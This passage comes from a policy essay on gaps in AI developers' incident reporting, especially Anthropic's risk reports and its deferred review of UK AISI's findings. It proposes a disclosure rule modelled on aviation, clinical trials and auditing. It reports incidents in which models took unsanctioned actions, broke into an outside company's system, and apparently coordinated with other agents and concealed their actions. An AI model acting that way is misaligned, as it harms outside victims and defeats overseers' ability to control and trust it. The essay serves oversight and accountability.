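The rules on evidence give staff similar discretion. For each model, a risk report must give the results of capability and alignment evaluations and, "as appropriate", other evidence that Anthropic considered. An incident in a contractor's hacking test could reasonably count as other evidence, but staff decide what is appropriate, and the policy doesn't require them to say what they chose to leave out.

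Anthropic has a firmer rule for its own precautions, which requires it to report noteworthy cases where its practices differed from those described in its previous report. The August risk report included a lapse of this general kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the problem lasted eleven months. The policy has no equivalent rule for cases where a model behaved worse than the previous report led readers to expect.

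### Coverage dates and unreleased models

Each risk report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest date allowed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this date was before the release of Opus 5. It was also eight days before Anthropic started searching for incidents and ten days before UK AISI's affected runs began.

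A month is a reasonable time to write and check a long document. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, commented that a gap that long would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Because of the gap, the report didn't have to address UK AISI's incident, even though UK AISI had published its account ten days before the report appeared.

The policy lets Anthropic include newer information without promising that it will be complete. This probably explains how the report could cite recent cybersecurity incidents despite its July coverage date. A partial update can be harder to interpret than a strict cut-off, because readers who see two events from after the coverage date might assume there were no others.

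The policy also doesn't make clear how the coverage date applies to incidents that happened before it but that staff found later. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, well before 15 July, but the company found it after that date. The policy covers the risks of models and actions "as of" the coverage date, which could mean everything that had happened by then or only what Anthropic knew by then. If it means only what Anthropic knew, a report would have to consider fewer incidents if the company were slow to find them.

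If Anthropic published its next risk report six months after the August one, an incident from 16 July, just after the August report's coverage date, might not appear in a risk report until mid-February, about seven months later. Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A serious incident involving an existing model doesn't trigger this requirement. Anthropic can revise a risk report voluntarily, and METR (2026) expected it to revise part of the February report after METR's review.

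Anthropic's reports cover unreleased models only if Anthropic decides that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, or chooses to include them. The August report described one called Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it was an exploratory version the company didn't intend to release, though Axios also reported that staff used it heavily. According to Zvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

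This is a sensible way to catch unusually powerful models that never get a system card. But it selects models by their risk relative to earlier ones. The research model that broke into an unrelated company's system might not have qualified, because Anthropic expected it to be about as capable as Mythos 5. An unreleased model could therefore cause a serious incident without its developer having to discuss that model in either a system card or a risk report.

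### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and enforceable promises

There is less evidence of a stronger duty at other companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's policies as expressing an intention to explore ways to hold the companies accountable, such as oversight by boards or third parties. That intention would not commit any of them to list excluded incidents or set a date for a postponed review. The comparison used a version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, long before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show whether OpenAI's later revisions added such a rule.

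Whether a promise can be enforced also depends on which document it appears in. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and leaves legal requirements to documents like the compliance framework. If Anthropic promised in the compliance framework to date every deferred review, California could penalise it for failing to do so. The promise to review UK AISI's transcripts appeared in a research post, so missing it would probably have damaged only Anthropic's credibility.

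## What rules should govern exclusions and deferred reviews?

If Anthropic had never reviewed UK AISI's transcripts, it would probably have broken no rule. Aviation, medicine, software security and financial auditing all have rules for incomplete or late reports, and parts of those rules could work for AI incidents. Experience in aviation and medicine also shows how often people miss deadlines that nobody enforces.

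### Air accidents

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The investigating country must name a lead investigator and start immediately. For an accident to an aircraft over 2,250 kg, it must normally send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other countries involved within 30 days. It must publish a final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. If the report takes longer, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues. These rules are from the 2020 edition, reprinted by France's accident investigation authority, BEA (2024). IFALPA's newer summary, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), gives the same deadlines.

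The preliminary report sets out facts, while the final report also covers causes where investigators can establish them. Anthropic's July post mixed the two.

Under Annex 13, the investigating country may keep its preliminary report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first document the public is sure to get may therefore be an interim statement a year after the crash. That would be far too slow for AI, where Anthropic released a new model 13 days after it deferred its review. The sequence of reports is worth copying, but the deadlines would need to be much shorter.

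Under Annex 13, if the investigating country publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, another participating country may also ask it for permission to release the safety issues. If the requesting country gets no answer within 30 days, it should release them after coordinating with the other participating countries. If significant new evidence turns up after an investigation has closed, the country that conducted it must reopen it.

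Participating countries also get 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report. The investigators must either amend the draft to reflect the substance of those comments or, if the commenting country prefers, append them. An AI company could treat internal disagreements similarly. In September, Anthropic wrote that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how to read the evidence. A short appendix of dissenting views would have shown readers which conclusions those disagreements affected.

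These standards took decades to develop. According to ISASI's *The Timely Release of Annex 13 Final Reports* (2024), publishing final reports was only a recommended practice in 1979 and became a standard in 1994. The anniversary statement was recommended in 2001 and became a standard in 2010. The remedy for when nothing is published followed in 2019, although ICAO's guidance mentions four years as a reasonable time to wait for a report.

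Many final reports on air accidents are still missing. ISASI, the professional society of air accident investigators, says that final reports are public for 74% of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2021 involving aircraft over 5,700 kg. The airline association IATA found public final reports for only 57% of accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023, according to FlightGlobal. The two figures cover different kinds of events, so they don't show that compliance got worse. When IATA presented its figure in September 2025, even the most recent events it counted were more than 20 months old. One of the missing reports concerns the 2022 crash of a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737, which killed 132 people.

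The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the most common source of delay is parallel criminal or judicial proceedings, and also mentions national security. In March 2026, ICAO adopted standards meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). The standards allow a country to hand an investigation to another country or a regional body, or to invite ICAO or other countries to observe. A company that investigates its own model always has a conflict of interest, so outside observers would be useful there too.

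### Clinical trials

Medical researchers have to deal with the omission of participants from a trial's results and of whole trials from the published record.

Suppose 100 people start taking a drug and 20 stop because it makes them sick. A paper that covered only the other 80 would make the drug look easier to tolerate than it is. Under CONSORT, a guideline that many medical journals use, researchers should therefore report how many participants they lost or excluded from each group after random assignment, and why. Readers can use the numbers to work out how far the missing people could have changed the result.

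US law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to register them publicly, so that people can see when a trial is missing from the published results. Organisers must normally report results within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. An organiser that wants more time for good cause must explain why and estimate when it will submit the results. When Anthropic promised in September to do a review later, it didn't give a reason for the delay or an expected date.

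In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 participants, with the matching journal articles. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The drugs' overall effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the agency's data.

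Of the 36 trials that the agency considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, and another 11 appeared in articles that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result. If those 11 articles had matched the agency's view, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. The missing trials therefore raised the apparent share of positive trials from 51% to 73%, and the misleading articles raised it from 73% to 94%, so the two problems distorted the record about equally.

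A list of excluded incidents would help reveal omissions, but not misleading accounts of the incidents a company did include. To catch those, someone has to compare the accounts with the original records. Turner and colleagues could do this because a regulator held its own copy of the evidence.

A legal deadline doesn't fully solve the first problem either. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Organisers reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The median time to report results was 424 days, 59 days longer than the law allowed. The regulator could have fined organisers for each day of delay, but had never done so when the study appeared.

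Companies complied much more often than universities and other non-commercial organisers. One likely reason is that large drug companies employ people whose job is to file these results, while a university researcher may have moved on to another project. If that's right, making one person responsible for a deferred review could do more to get it done than a public promise from the organisation.

### Software flaws and company accounts

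Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days and may add 14 if the maker is about to release a fix. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update.

In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days will end, but doesn't yet describe the flaw. This shows that a notice can identify what is pending without helping an attacker much.

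These deadlines are hard to ignore because the finder controls publication. A slow software maker can't stop Project Zero from publishing on day 91, and Anthropic couldn't have postponed UK AISI's August report. But Anthropic alone controlled when its own review appeared, so if it had missed a deadline, nobody else could have published the review.

Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about something important in a company's accounts gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that matter. If the effects could be both important and widespread, the auditor gives no opinion. In either case, the auditor must explain why.

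By that standard, Anthropic could have left the September assessment's conclusions about Opus 4.7 unqualified, because UK AISI's incident had little bearing on that analysis. For Mythos 5, the assessment had covered one of the ten known runs in which the model acted against outsiders. Its analysis could stand as a description of that run, but Anthropic should have postponed general statements about whether the model coordinates or conceals things.

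A related standard, number 560, covers facts that emerge later. Auditors must look for relevant events up to the date of their report. After that they don't have to keep searching, but they must act if they learn of something that would have changed the report. If the company won't correct accounts it has already issued, the auditor must try to stop people from relying on the audit report. The same rule seems fair for AI companies. Anthropic had no duty to keep re-examining its July post, but it should have put a notice on the page once it had rejected the post's main explanation.

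### Proposals for AI

Researchers have already adapted some of these ideas to AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries to set out the choices a designer must make, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that companies keep logs of an agent's activity, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators.

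*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for outsiders to report flaws in AI models, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every developer that might have the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

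These proposals would improve the evidence considerably, but they mainly cover what people should record and report. A company could probably follow most of them and still put off an awkward review indefinitely.

Public databases can't fill this gap because they depend on information that is already public. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, covers the July disclosure. An AI system used press coverage to write the summary and explain why the event counts as an incident. The monitor is useful because the developer doesn't control it, but it couldn't have included the January incident before Anthropic disclosed it.

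### A rule for AI incidents

The rule below combines these practices. No regulator or company has adopted it. It would apply whenever a company publishes an alignment assessment or a report on incidents.

1. The company lists every incident it knows of that is relevant to the report's subject, including those reported by outsiders, and marks each one as covered, partly covered or left out. It may group minor incidents by type and give a count. If it knows of no others, it says so.
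2. It gives a reason for each incident that it leaves out or studies less closely.
3. For each deferred review, it gives a publication date and names the person responsible. The date falls within 90 days of when the company learned of the incident.
4. If the company misses the date, it publishes an interim statement that day and every 30 days afterwards, with the facts established so far, the cause of the delay and a new date.
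5. It limits its conclusions to the incidents covered. If it reports that some behaviour was absent, and an incident it left out may include that behaviour, it says so in the same paragraph.
6. When the review appears, the company adds a dated note to the first report, with a link and a list of any conclusions that have changed.
7. It releases the transcripts. If it withholds any, it explains why and names an outside organisation that has read them. That organisation may publish its own account of the facts if the review is more than 90 days late.

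The deadline in item 3 runs from when the company learned of the incident, because otherwise the company could gain time by delaying its first report. Ninety days seems achievable, because Anthropic's review appeared 80 days after UK AISI's report, and the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Two cases are little evidence for setting a deadline, and a company with more experience might adjust it.

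The first item is the hardest to enforce, because a company that wants to hide an incident can leave it off the list. A company could partly solve this by keeping the kind of incident log that METR has asked for and numbering each incident as soon as staff find it. If it then published incidents 1 to 6 and 8, an outside reviewer with access to the log could ask about number 7. Trial registration works for the same reason, since it is harder to leave something out unnoticed after it has a number. Numbering wouldn't help with incidents that nobody has found.

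Item 5 requires more than a general disclaimer because readers are much less likely to miss a warning in the paragraph it applies to.

### Objections to the rule

Listing the exclusions would take little work in a case like September's, which involved five incidents. Describing every time a model ignored an instruction could take a lot of work, so the rule lets companies report counts for minor cases instead. The deferred review could take weeks of skilled work. But the rule sets a deadline for the review and doesn't prescribe a method, so a small company could read the transcripts carefully and skip the experiments that Anthropic ran.

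Deadlines might also encourage companies to publish weak explanations just to meet them. This is a real risk, given how quickly Anthropic had to withdraw its July explanation. The interim statement is meant to reduce this risk by letting a company publish what the model did on day 90, say that it doesn't yet know why, and keep investigating.

Victims' privacy is a stronger objection, particularly when the victim is one person with a small software project. Annex 13 forbids investigators to disclose the names of people involved, and allows sensitive records into the final report only when they are relevant to the analysis. The same approach would work for most AI incidents. A company could write "a software maintainer" and leave out the project's name. If even that would identify the person, the company could say it is withholding one incident at the victim's request, and have the outside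 reader confirm this. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by its four incidents, so there was no longer a risk that a victim would first learn of the attack from the press.

Security rarely justifies leaving an incident off the list altogether, since an entry need not explain how the attack worked. There may be exceptions, such as an unrepaired flaw so obvious that any mention would lead attackers to it. The company could then delay the entry until it has fixed the flaw, as software makers do. If a transcript contains a working attack, an outside reader could read it and summarise the relevant parts for everyone else. ISASI describes aviation investigations in which a few authorised staff do this with information that could affect national security.

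The most serious objection is that companies might disclose less. If disclosing an exclusion brings deadlines, monthly updates and an outside reader, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to mention the exclusion, or not to publish an assessment at all.

In aviation, Annex 13 keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings about blame and restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, partly because people might otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators. AI companies could protect their employees' statements for the same reason. The argument is weaker for model transcripts, because a model doesn't face the lawsuits or career damage that might make a pilot say less in the cockpit. Published transcripts could still spoil future tests, which is a reason to ask developers to filter them out of training data.

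The rule is also meant to discourage silence by requiring every company to publish a statement about other incidents, even if it has none to report. A company that wrote "we know of no others" while hiding one would take a much bigger risk than a company that said nothing, because an employee or victim could later prove the statement false. Only a law or a customer's contract could bind a company that publishes nothing, and a law would have to apply to all large developers so that the most open company doesn't look the most dangerous.

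### Applying the rule to the September assessment

Anthropic met parts of the rule in September without having any obligation to do so.

| Item | What Anthropic did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of incidents | Named its own four and UK AISI's, but gave no count of milder cases | Partly |
| 2. Reasons | Explained why it had studied the January incident less, but not why it had left out UK AISI's | Partly |
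| 3. Date and person | Said it planned a review, with neither | No |
| 4. Interim statement | Had no date to miss | Not applicable |
| 5. Limited conclusions | Wrote about "these incidents", but did not mention UK AISI's contrary findings beside its claims | Partly |
| 6. Note on the earlier report | Explained in September why it had rejected its July explanation, but left the July post unmarked | Partly |
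| 7. Transcripts | Released one of seven, had given a reason for withholding others, and gave METR wide access | Mostly |

Items 2, 3 and 5 would have taken only a few extra sentences, and Anthropic had a good precedent of its own. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave an evidence cut-off and named one newer model that the report covered and two that it did not. It also said it had left out most later evidence because it wanted the analysis to apply to similar future models. That report was about a single model and the incidents came from several, but the same kind of statement would have worked.

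Item 6 would have been just as easy. Anthropic could have added a dated note to the July post, as it did when it corrected the September assessment a day after publishing it.

Anthropic could have printed the following coverage statement using only what was public on 9 September. The words in parentheses stand for details only Anthropic could supply.

> This assessment covers four incidents, involving seven runs. We studied three in depth. We have made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth, from January 2026, because we found it recently and it involved an early version of an older model. METR will investigate all four. Our searches also found (number) less serious incidents, which we do not discuss here. We know of one other relevant incident. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. We have not included those runs because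 (reason). (Name) is responsible for our review of them, which we will publish by 2 November 2026. If we miss that date, we will publish the facts we have established and a new date. In the four incidents covered here, we found no attempt by Claude to coordinate with other agents or conceal its actions. UK AISI has reported both behaviours in the incident we have not yet reviewed, so we draw no general conclusion about whether Mythos 5 behaves in these ways. We are releasing one transcript and withholding the other six to protect the organisations affected, but METR can read them.

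The date in the second paragraph is 90 days after UK AISI's report, by which time Anthropic certainly knew of the incident. Anthropic published its review on 23 October, ten days before that date, so the rule would not have made the review appear sooner. But while they waited, readers would have known that the missing incident included coordination and concealment, and they would have had a date after which they could fairly complain. UK AISI held the original records, so it could also have checked the statement's description of its findings and said publicly if it was wrong.
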